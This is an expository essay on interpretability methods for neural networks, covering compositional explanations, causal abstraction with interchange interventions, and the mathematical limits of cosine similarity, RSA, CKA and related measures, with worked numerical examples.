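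More pictures help only if they include an animal such as the platypus, which has a bill but no feathers. Even then, if one picture in a thousand shows a platypus, the wrong label still agrees with the component 99.9 percent of the time, which most people would call a close match. An intervention is more efficient. If the researcher shows the network a duck and sets b to 0 while leaving a at 1, the component should switch off if the label is right, but it stays on.

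The difference doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict the network's outputs on pictures of ducks, geese, cats and dogs. But an explanation by parts is also supposed to cover combinations that nobody has observed, and the labels disagree on those.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the causal structure of an explanation to be faithful, in addition to requiring matching values. They also adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that copying it in from another input can make the network treat the present input as having the property.

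These conditions are a clear improvement, but the component above can meet all three under the wrong label. Its output carries perfect information about "a AND b" on the pictures. Removing it makes the network worse at recognising ducks, and copying its output from a duck picture into a cat picture makes the network more likely to answer "duck". To rule out the wrong label, the researcher has to choose an intervention whose effect would differ depending on which label is correct.

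### Recovering what each component computes

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) aims to state in full what an explanation by parts requires. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes connect, but readers need little of it to follow the main ideas.

Gauderis and colleagues separate a network's *syntax* from its *semantics*. The syntax is a wiring diagram that lists the components and their connections. The semantics is what each component computes, for example a particular matrix multiplication. One can describe a component in human terms either directly from its place in the diagram, or by first identifying the function it computes and then describing that function. Gauderis and colleagues require both routes to give the same description.

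A researcher who used only a network's diagram might label two components differently because they sit in different places, even though they compute the same function. If she used only the network's overall behaviour, she would give the same explanation for two networks that reach the same answers by different mechanisms.

Labels such as "dog" don't fit this requirement well. A unit itself only computes a number from the previous layer's activations, usually by a weighted sum. One unit could respond to dogs and another with identical weights to cars, because they receive different inputs. "Dog" therefore describes the unit together with everything before it. A researcher can treat all of this as a single component, but that doesn't explain how its parts produce the response.

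It is also possible to satisfy the requirement trivially, by describing every component as "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore add *compositional faithfulness*, which asks that one can work back from the description to the function. Let F_c be the function that component c computes, let R(ℓ_c) be the function that one would reconstruct from its description ℓ_c, and let d measure how far apart two functions are. Then every component must satisfy

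$$d\big(F_c,\; R(\ell_c)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is a tolerance that the interpreter chooses. This is more demanding than matching activations. The word "dog" does not tell us how strongly a component responds to a half-hidden dog or to a wolf, and a cosine of 0.96 with a dog vector doesn't either. A researcher who wants a small ε has to supply a rule along with the name.

The choice of d matters as much as the tolerance. In the example of the bill and the feathers, the component's function returns a, and the function reconstructed from its label returns 1 only if a and b are both 1. If d is the average difference over the pictures, the distance is 0 and the wrong label is accepted. If d is the average difference over all four combinations of a and b, the distance is 0.25. Gauderis and colleagues note that d must cover interventions if the explanation is to be causally faithful, but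 they leave the interpreter to decide which ones.

The shortest statement of an explanation, measured in bits, is provably no longer than the combined length of three descriptions: one of the wiring, one of what each component computes, and one of how to put those computations into human terms. The proof uses two facts about description length. One can describe a whole by describing its parts and their arrangement, and one can describe the result of a translation by giving the original and the translation rule.

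Rewriting a network more compactly, without changing what it computes, therefore lowers this upper limit, unless the new parts are harder to interpret and the added difficulty, measured in bits, exceeds the saving. Their worked example, a small linear classifier for animals and their colours, takes 2,096 bits to describe as a single block. Splitting it into three components reduces this to 1,824 bits, and removing a connection that the colour component did not need reduces it to 1,744. The final version is also the easiest to explain, since the animal and colour computations no longer overlap.

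Gauderis and colleagues guarantee that compression makes large networks easier to understand if the researcher measures length with a code under which shorter models are never harder to interpret. They assume most of what one would like to find out, and they do not test it on a trained network.

### How errors accumulate

Gauderis and colleagues also state that reconstructing each component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if every reconstruction is exact. If each one is off by up to ε, how closely the whole is recovered depends on how later components transform the errors.

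Let the network's steps be f₁, f₂ and so on, and let the reconstructed steps be g₁, g₂ and so on. Start both from the same input, and write x_k and y_k for their values after k steps and e_k for the distance between those values. Suppose each reconstructed step is within ε of the real one for any value it receives, and no step of the network enlarges the distance between two values by more than a factor L. Then

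$$e_k \;\le\; \underbrace{\|f_k(x_{k-1}) - f_k(y_{k-1})\|}_{\text{earlier error, amplified}} + \underbrace{\|f_k(y_{k-1}) - g_k(y_{k-1})\|}_{\text{new error}} \;\le\; L\,e_{k-1} + \varepsilon$$

The starting error is zero, so the limit is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. With ε = 0.05, three steps give at most 0.0875 if L = 0.5, and at most 1.05 if L = 4. The gap widens quickly with depth:

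| Amplification L | Limit after 3 steps | Limit after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0875 | 0.0999 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.05 | about 17,500 |

If L is less than 1, the total error stays below ε/(1 − L) however many steps there are. If L is greater than 1, it can grow exponentially.

We can turn this around to find when approximate matches are good enough. If the output may be off by at most T, then n steps require

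$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{T}{1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}}$$

Suppose a classifier's highest score exceeds the runner-up by 0.2. An error below 0.1 in each score then cannot change its answer, so T can be just under 0.1. With three steps and L = 0.5, ε can be as large as about 0.057, so a tolerance of 0.05 is small enough. If L = 4, ε has to be below about 0.005, and the same tolerance is ten times too large. The acceptable error also depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

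Composition therefore doesn't always need the identical contents that Fodor and Lepore demanded. Similar parts can be combined safely when later steps shrink the differences between them. But the parts may have to be more similar than researchers usually accept. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.96 are 0.28 apart. To be only 0.05 apart, they would need a cosine of nearly 0.999.

These limits describe the worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller. Amplification usually differs by direction. Of the two units that received the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) in the earlier example, one removed the difference between the vectors and the other enlarged it nearly five times. Errors can also cancel. To get a realistic estimate, a researcher would have to measure amplification along the directions in which her reconstructions err.

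The derivation requires f_k and g_k to match within the tolerance at y_{k−1}, a value from the explanation that the network itself may never produce. Comparing them at the network's own activations avoids this problem, but the error bound then depends on how much the explanation's steps amplify errors, instead of the network's steps. Close matches on the data are then enough to limit the output error on the same data. They do not limit the error after an intervention, which may put the network into a state that no input produces.

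Gauderis and colleagues do not give such a bound. They set a tolerance for each component and separately allow one for the whole network when someone rewrites it, but they don't derive either from the other. Researchers can test the whole network directly. Gauderis and colleagues say that attribution graphs, which trace how features in a simplified copy of a network lead to an output, hold only the overall behaviour to a tolerance. This controls the output error, but the parts of the copy need not correspond to anything in the original.

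### Causal abstraction

Since the choice of interventions makes such a difference, causal abstraction chooses them systematically, by deriving them from the proposed explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm for this has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair are the same, and B₂ is 1 if those in the second pair are. The answer is "yes" if B₁ equals B₂.

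The following network, simplified from theirs, solves the task for inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first layer has four units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

Later units compute the difference between h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and the network outputs "yes" if that difference is zero. B₁ corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together, not to any single unit. h₁ and h₂ are both 0 when the first pair matches, and exactly one is 1 when it doesn't. We can therefore read B₁ as 1 whenever h₁ = h₂, and read B₂ from h₃ and h₄ in the same way.

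To test this reading, a researcher can use an *interchange intervention*, which sets part of a network to the value it would have had for a different input. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is "no". For (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair doesn't match, and h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 0. The researcher copies these two values into the run on the first input. According to the algorithm, this changes B₁ from 1 to 0, making it equal to B₂, so the answer should become "yes". In the network, h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ are now both 1, so their difference is zero and the answer does become "yes".

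An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network N if this kind of agreement holds for every intervention in a suitable set. Formally, there must be a map τ from the network's states to the algorithm's and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that for each intervention i,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. In practice, researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage of tested interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

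Interchange interventions can often separate features that always occur together in the data. In the duck example, the researcher can run the network on a picture of a duck and replace only the feathers unit's activation with the one from a picture of a cat. This gives a = 1 and b = 0, although neither picture has that combination, and the label "a AND b" fails. The method requires the network to represent a and b in separate places. If the network had merged them into a single unit before the component, no interchange at that unit could set them to different values.

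An algorithm's variables seldom correspond to separate groups of units in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a network on the same-or-different task and could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of units, but could match them to groups of coordinates after rotating a layer's activation space. To intervene on a variable in a rotated space, one applies an invertible map φ to the layer's activations, overwrites some of the new coordinates, applies the inverse of φ to return to ordinary activations, and runs the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search trains φ until the interventions have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

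A concept vector could contribute to an explanation by parts because a direction found by similarity may be one coordinate of a suitable rotation. Researchers can use cosine similarity to pick a candidate direction, then use interchange interventions to test whether changing that coordinate has the effect the algorithm requires.

### Aligning almost any algorithm with a network

The test is only as strict as the limits on φ. If φ is a rotation, it can change which directions count as coordinates but cannot do much computing of its own. Nothing in the general definition requires φ to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

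- there are no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers, as with text or digital images
- every layer gives a different activation vector to each input, so no information about the input is lost
- at every layer, there is some activation vector that leads to each possible output
- the algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer
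- the network gives the correct answer for every input.

Most of these conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second. The third can fail in some networks because of limits in the final layer.

The proof uses φ as a lookup table. Since each input has its own activation vector, φ can map that vector to the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. It stores this value in one coordinate and the remaining information in the spare coordinates. When a researcher overwrites the coordinate, the inverse of φ returns an activation vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. The network appears to respond to the variable correctly because φ and its inverse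 supply the link between the variable's values and the activations.

The theorem requires the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs when nobody intervenes, so it does not imply that an image classifier can add numbers. But if several algorithms give those outputs, the test cannot show which of them the network uses, and we need to know this to explain the network through its parts.

A perfect map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of varying complexity. On the same-or-different task, they used a small three-layer network. With linear maps, accuracy for the variables B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer represents them there. With a flexible nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 percent even in a network with random weights,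 which had not learned the task.

They then turned to language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model showed no skill at the task until about step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only once training had finished.

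The results on random models go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that already solves the task. They suggest that a powerful map can learn the task itself and use the network only to pass on the answer. But not every algorithm was easy to align in practice. For the same-or-different task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing, with every kind of map. They think their nonlinear map was too small, since the network's activations seem to contain the item.

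The maps were also less general than their scores suggest. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. It had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a rule about word order.

### Restricting the maps

The result brings back an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued around 1990 that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then almost any object implements almost any computation. Philosophers hoped to avoid this by also requiring the mapping to preserve causal relations. Geiger and colleagues accept that Sutter's theorem creates the same problem for causal abstraction, even though that method is meant to preserve causal relations.

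They show how this can happen with another circuit for the same-or-different task. One of its units, D₂, computes the answer from all four inputs in a single step. Another, D₁, checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on it. No unit checks the second pair. We can still define B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ equals D₂, and this always gives the right value for the second pair. The circuit then counts as implementing the algorithm with two intermediate variables. But setting B₁ to 0 now requires rewiring D₂ so that it checks only the second pair and outputs the opposite result, which means the intervention adds the separate check that the circuit was supposed to contain.

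Geiger and colleagues argue that even a contrived map tells us how to control the network in terms we understand, which is much of what people want from a causal explanation. If the aim is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour, they find it hard to see what more we could ask for. This seems too generous when the map is a lookup table, because someone who has to know the right answer for every input before she can intervene gains little from the explanation.

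Their more persuasive reply is that we usually want to predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes or two faces match, and we conclude that she uses the general algorithm. We then expect her to do the same with arrows, once she can tell up from down. A map fitted to particular inputs gives no reason to expect this, as the failure on new names shows. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this may justify restricting φ to linear maps in neural networks. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. They also expect that brains, for example, may need a different restriction.

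Sutter and colleagues also advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. They found that linear maps were more accurate when the language model itself performed better, which they consider suggestive, but they admit that they cannot formally justify this intuition. In some cases even a linear map scored higher on the task than the network did, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Researchers who trained classifiers on activations had already faced this problem, because a sufficiently powerful classifier can compute a concept that the network never computes. They did not agree on a solution.

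The description lengths used by Gauderis and colleagues suggest another restriction, which is to count the length of the map as part of the length of the explanation. A rotation takes relatively few bits to describe, while a lookup table needs an entry for every input and soon becomes longer than the behaviour it is supposed to explain. This restriction would rule out the maps in Sutter's proof without forbidding all nonlinear ones. It would not settle closer cases, because the length of the description needed to put a component's function into human terms depends on who is interpreting it.

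A researcher who finds directions by cosine similarity has accepted the strictest of these limits. A single fixed direction is too simple to contain a lookup table, so if interventions along it have the predicted effects on new inputs, those effects probably come from the network's own computation. But she will miss anything the network stores in another form. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model had been shown to store nonlinearly, but smaller networks provide examples. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks represented each symbol by the direction of a vector and its place in the sequence by the vector's length. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it could identify the symbol but not its position.

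## What similarity measures determine mathematically

The length of a vector is not the only thing that a similarity measure can ignore. Klabunde and colleagues call a measure m *invariant* to a group of transformations if its score stays the same whenever one applies a transformation from the group to either layer. With R and R′ for the two activation matrices and φ and φ′ for the transformations,

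$$m(R, R') = m\big(\varphi(R), \varphi'(R')\big)$$

If a transformation changes some fact about a layer but not the similarity score, the score is no evidence about that fact. If a transformation changes the score but the rest of the network can compensate so that no output changes, the score partly reflects something that doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

### Stretching one axis

The table shows how four measures respond to changes in a layer. For the cosine, both vectors undergo the change. RSA here means correlating straight-line distances, as in the earlier examples. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of one layer's units that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the other's.

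| Change to the activations | Cosine | RSA | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect them | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Multiply all units by the same positive number | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Add the same vector to every activation | can change | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Multiply each unit by a different positive number | can change | can change | can change | no effect |

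Adding a vector to every activation is harmless for concept vectors that come from subtracting averages, because the added vector cancels. Scaling the units separately is more serious. Suppose a layer has two units, and the vectors for two concepts are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is 0, so their cosine is 0, and a researcher might conclude that the network treats the concepts as unrelated. Now multiply the first unit's activations by 3. The vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and

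$$\cos = \frac{3 \times 3 - 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{10}} = 0.8$$

Suppose two activation vectors in a layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate by 3, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine becomes 0.8. A unit in the next layer with weights (3, 2) received 3 + 2 = 5 from the first vector and 3 − 2 = 1 from the second before this change. If we divide its first weight by 3, its weights become (1, 2) and it still receives 5 and 1. If we do this for every unit that takes input from the layer, the network's outputs stay the same for every input, even though the cosine has changed.

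RSA and CKA have the same problem. In the first example of RSA, tripling the activation of layer A's first unit changes the layer's three distances from 3, 4 and 5 to 9, 4 and about 9.8. Layer A's RSA score with layer B drops from 0.98 to −0.06, and its CKA score drops from 0.96 to 0.63. But the next layer can pick out the dog as before if it now subtracts only a third of the first unit's activation.

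CCA avoids the problem because invertible linear maps don't change its score, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that this invariance also prevents it from distinguishing some layers. If two layers of the same width have at least as many units as there are test inputs, and no input's activation vector in either layer is a weighted sum of the others, then some invertible linear map turns one layer into the other. Any measure that ignores all such maps must therefore give both layers the same score. With 500 pictures and 1,000 units, CCA would find a perfect match even between unrelated layers.

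Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale can be informative. They found that activations in networks that started from different random weights varied most along similar directions, and a measure that ignores scale discards this information. So although a network's outputs do not determine the scale of its units, training may do so in practice.

### What training settles

What a similarity measure determines depends on the training objective. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies embeddings, or learned vectors, for recommending items to users. Its linear model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying one coordinate by 3 in every user vector and dividing it by 3 in every item vector leaves every prediction unchanged.

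Training usually adds a penalty on large weights, and Steck and colleagues compared two such penalties. The first applies to the product of the two weight matrices, which the rescaling does not change, so all the rescaled solutions are equally good and the cosines are arbitrary. In the extreme case where there are as many dimensions as items, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

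The second penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, and it does determine the cosines. A single unit illustrates why. If its incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, their squares add up to 2. If the weights are 3 and 1/3, the unit has the same effect, but the squares add up to about 9.1, so the penalty rules this version out.

Steck and colleagues leave open whether the second penalty, which gives a unique answer, also gives the best measure of similarity in meaning. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, the pattern of similarities between items varied greatly with the rescaling. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because different layers may be trained with different penalties.

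*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) responds that the problem lies in the training objective, not the cosine. If training keeps every vector at length 1, nobody can rescale the coordinates separately. This is correct, but rescaling the vectors to length 1 after ordinary training does not have the same effect, because dividing (3, 1) and (3, −1) by their lengths leaves their cosine at 0.8. A researcher who computes cosines in somebody else's network would have to check which constraints its training imposed.

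### Inner products derived from a model's outputs

Another response is to replace the ordinary dot product with one that the model's behaviour determines. A language model's last layer holds a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model scores a token by taking the dot product of its vector with the final activation, then converts the scores to probabilities. Multiplying the final activations by any invertible matrix, and the token vectors by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every probability unchanged. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) draws on a theorem that is nearly the converse: if two such models have sufficiently varied vectors and give the same probabilities, their final activations must be related by an invertible linear map. The outputs therefore determine the final activations only up to an invertible linear map,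 and such a map can change the cosine between two activations.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a *causal inner product*. It makes two concepts perpendicular whenever they are causally separable, meaning that one can vary freely without the other, as a word's language can vary without its gender. One version is

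$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^{\top}\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

where γ is the vector of a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. Dividing by the covariance cancels any stretching. Suppose the token vectors vary equally along two uncorrelated axes, and that the concept vectors, which are differences between token vectors, are (1, 1) and (1, −1). If someone triples the first activation and divides the first token coordinate by 3 to compensate, the concept vectors become (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1). Their ordinary cosine changes from 0 to −0.8. The first coordinate's variance is now a ninth of what it was, so the causal inner product counts that coordinate nine times as heavily, and 9 × 1/9 − 1 is still 0.

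The evidence that this inner product also captures meaning is weaker. Park and colleagues found that separable concepts in the language model LLaMA-2 were nearly perpendicular under it. But according to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that even random concepts are close to perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

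A more direct approach is to measure how far a change in a layer alters the output probabilities. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) does this with the Fisher metric:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\delta h}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta h^{\top} G\, \delta h, \qquad G = J^{\top} H J$$

KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, and δh is a small change in the layer's activation. J describes how the final activation responds to such a change, and H is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current probabilities. For example, suppose a model assigns equal probability to two answers, and the difference between their scores depends on a two-unit layer with weights (4, −3), as in the first cosine example. The step (0.3, 0.4) leaves the difference and the probabilities unchanged, while the nearly parallel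 step (0.4, 0.3) raises the difference by 0.7, giving a KL of about 0.06.

G compares directions by their effects, in line with the argument over "similar in what respect?" However, it is accurate only for small changes. Because J and H depend on the input, two directions may also be close for one picture and far apart for another. A researcher who wants a component with the same role in every context would still have to find out how G varies between contexts.

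The choice of inner product also affects cosine comparisons between two common kinds of concept vector, differences of averages and classifier weights. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that stretching a layer's activations changes these vectors in opposite ways. For example, if both vectors are (1, 1), their cosine is 1. Tripling the first unit's activation changes the difference of averages to (3, 1), but the classifier then needs weights of (1/3, 1) to give the same answers as before, so the cosine falls to 0.6. *FishBack* (2026) shows that this matters for steering, because adding a classifier's weights to an activation assumes the ordinary dot product, and a metric based on the model's outputs can give a different direction.

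Whether cosine similarity is meaningful also depends on where in the model it is measured. An attention head compares words through the dot products of "query" and "key" vectors, so any invertible map of the queries can be offset by a corresponding map of the keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that the cosine between two keys is not a property of the function the model computes. Changing the queries and keys this way does not affect the residual stream, the running total to which a transformer's layers add their results, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines there.

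Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model has one particular set of weights, and that its cosines are facts about that model. But they argue that any further claim requires showing that the cosines are stable across training runs.

### Four types of solution in linear networks

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out exactly how far a task determines the internal geometry of a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear units. An input x gives the hidden activation W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. Many pairs of weight matrices reach the lowest possible error on the training data. Braun and colleagues distinguish four overlapping types of solution according to what else, if anything, the weights keep as small as possible, with size measured by the sum of squared entries. For each type, they ask whether the training data determine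 the dot products between the hidden activations for every pair of inputs.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Do the data fix the table? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | the size of the overall map W₂W₁ | no |
| Minimum representation-norm | the size of the hidden activations plus that of W₂ | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | the size of W₁ plus that of W₂ | yes |

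General linear and least-squares solutions leave the geometry of hidden activations almost unconstrained. For a task in which networks learned the places of items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose a solution whose hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant. For the two minimum-norm types of solution, the data determine the similarity table, although one can still rotate the layer without changing it. The table for the minimum representation-norm solution reflected the hierarchy, while the table for the minimum weight-norm solution reflected a mixture of the hierarchy and input similarity.

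They then let networks drift randomly among solutions of each type and tracked the RSA scores. Scores that involved a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between two networks of the same minimum-norm type stayed constant. Networks of different minimum-norm types matched imperfectly even when they computed the same function. RSA therefore tracked function only when both networks were under the same constraint and that constraint fixed the table.

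Even in that case, a perfect score does not show that the functions are identical. The formulas for minimum representation-norm solutions imply that the table depends only on the dot products between the network's outputs for different inputs. A second network trained with the labels "dog" and "cat" swapped throughout would have the same table but give the opposite answers.

Braun and colleagues also asked why a network reaches one type of solution rather than another. Requiring robustness to input noise selects least-squares solutions, which leave the geometry undetermined. Good performance on new data does not determine it either. Requiring robustness to random weight changes selects minimum representation-norm solutions. This gives some reason to expect task-related geometry in networks whose training favours small weights, though Braun and colleagues regard this tendency as a bias of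 training rather than a general law.

Nonlinear networks can also have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits using 1,024 hidden ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 digits, laid out together, resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still put every training image in the same class as before.

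### When a high score is enough

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach a more positive result. They start from the idea that the information in a layer is usable only by a reader able to extract it. They describe the reader by a *predictor family* 𝒱, the set of functions that it may apply. To score how well one layer, Z₁, reconstructs another, Z₂, they take the best function in the family and compute the share of variance that it recovers:

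$$S(Z_1 \to Z_2) = 1 - \frac{\min_{\psi \in \mathcal{V}} \mathrm{MSE}\big(Z_2, \psi(Z_1)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_2)}$$

MSE is the average squared error. The representational similarity of the two layers is the lower of the scores in the two directions. The layers are *functionally* similar for a task if neither contains usable information about the right answers that the other lacks.

If each layer reconstructs the other perfectly, they are functionally similar for every task whose answers depend only on the input. This is because any function that works on Z₂ can also be used on Z₁, by first reconstructing Z₂ from it. The argument requires that each input always produce the same activation and that the family be closed under composition, meaning that applying two of its functions in turn is equivalent to applying another function in the family.

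Almudévar and Ortega compared representational similarity with accuracy under stitching, in which one network's later layers receive activations translated from another's. They tested 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, using three families of maps: rotations and reflections, the same with uniform scaling, and all affine maps (any linear map plus a constant shift). As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that accuracy after translation was more than 95 percent of the original. But many pairs with low representational similarity also met this threshold. This can happen when two layers both keep the information needed to identify an animal, but one discards the background and the other discards the animal's pose.

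The similarity score depends on which family of maps is allowed. An affine map can undo the tripling of layer A's first unit, so the original and stretched layers have a similarity of exactly 1 under affine maps, but less than 1 under rotations and uniform scaling alone. In fully connected networks, CKA and RSA agreed closely with the score for rotations with scaling (R² = 0.94 for CKA and 0.91 for RSA). This is an observed correlation, so the proof does not extend to a CKA score of, say, 0.95. Almudévar and Ortega did not test transformers or language models, and compared layers only within the same broad kind of architecture.

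Two layers can also get a nearly perfect similarity score when one lacks all the information a task needs. Suppose one layer has two uncorrelated units with variances of 99 and 1, and another layer has only the first unit. The second layer recovers 99 percent of the first layer's variance, and the CKA score is above 0.9999. But the second layer is useless for a task that depends only on the missing unit. Such imbalances are plausible in trained networks, since simple features often account for more of a layer's variance than complex ones.

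Braun and colleagues show that networks with the same representations can compute different functions. This is consistent with Almudévar and Ortega, because "function" has a different sense in each paper. Braun and colleagues mean the function that a network actually computes with its own output weights, whereas Almudévar and Ortega mean what the best available reader could compute from the layer. The networks with swapped labels have different functions in the first sense but are functionally similar in the second. The first sense matters more for an explanation by parts, because such an explanation has to describe the reader that the network really has.

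### Symmetries in the stimuli

Low similarity scores can mislead even when no layer has been stretched or reshaped. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) consider four neurons that represent an angle. The neurons' preferred angles are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron responds with the cosine of the difference between the stimulus and its preferred angle, or with 0 if the cosine is negative. The task does not determine where the first preferred angle should be.

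If the preferred angles are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, stimuli at 0 and 90 degrees produce the responses (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If all the preferred angles shift by 45 degrees, the same stimuli produce about (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A linear readout can recover the angle perfectly in both cases. But no rotation of the four-dimensional activation space turns one set of responses into the other, so the two sets differ under RSA and CKA.

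Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks that learned to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. Over 1,000 training runs, the networks settled on different offsets. The CKA score between two networks fell as their offsets diverged (correlation −0.91), but a network's offset had almost no relation to its reconstruction error (correlation 0.03).

With more neurons, the cosine between two stimuli a quarter-turn apart varies less, provided each neuron still responds to half the circle. It can vary by up to 0.5 with four neurons, about 0.10 with eight and about 0.02 with sixteen. However, training sometimes aligned the neurons into four groups or silenced all but four of them, which brought the variation back.

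The argument also requires a task that treats all rotations alike. Reading digits does not, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a difference in offset could affect performance. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth therefore do not claim that their result explains the differences they found between rotated images in standard vision models.

A low similarity score is evidence of a difference in function only if something besides the task, such as a shared penalty on the weights, has fixed the geometry of both networks, and the task leaves no symmetry unconstrained. A high score requires fewer assumptions, and if it is close enough to perfect, it shows that decoders of a certain kind can extract much the same information from both layers.

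### From a whole layer to one component

RSA and CKA scores do not determine what a single unit does. Suppose a layer has a dog unit and a car unit, each of which outputs 1 or 0. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees, and adjusting the next layer's weights to match, produces units that output (dog + car)/√2 and (car − dog)/√2. RSA and CKA both give the two layers a similarity score of 1, even though the rotated layer has no dog unit. Its dog direction is now (1, −1)/√2, which a researcher could find by working out the rotation but not from the score alone.

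Two of the changes that Braun and colleagues made to nonlinear networks are more troubling for labels on units. In one, they inserted units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Such a unit could match "dog" on every picture even though nothing in the network depended on it. In the other, they duplicated a unit and halved the outgoing weights of both copies. Each copy has the same activations as the original unit but half its influence on the next layer.

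Even for two components in the same layer, "similar" can mean several things that vary independently. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves this for sparse autoencoder features. Two features can add the same direction but never be active on the same input, for example if one is active when a quantity is at most 2 and the other when it is greater than 2. Two others can be active on all the same inputs, and to the same degree, but add perpendicular directions.

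Nearly parallel directions can have effects of opposite sign. For example, a unit in the next layer with weights (1, −1) receives −1 from (3, 4) and +1 from (4, 3).

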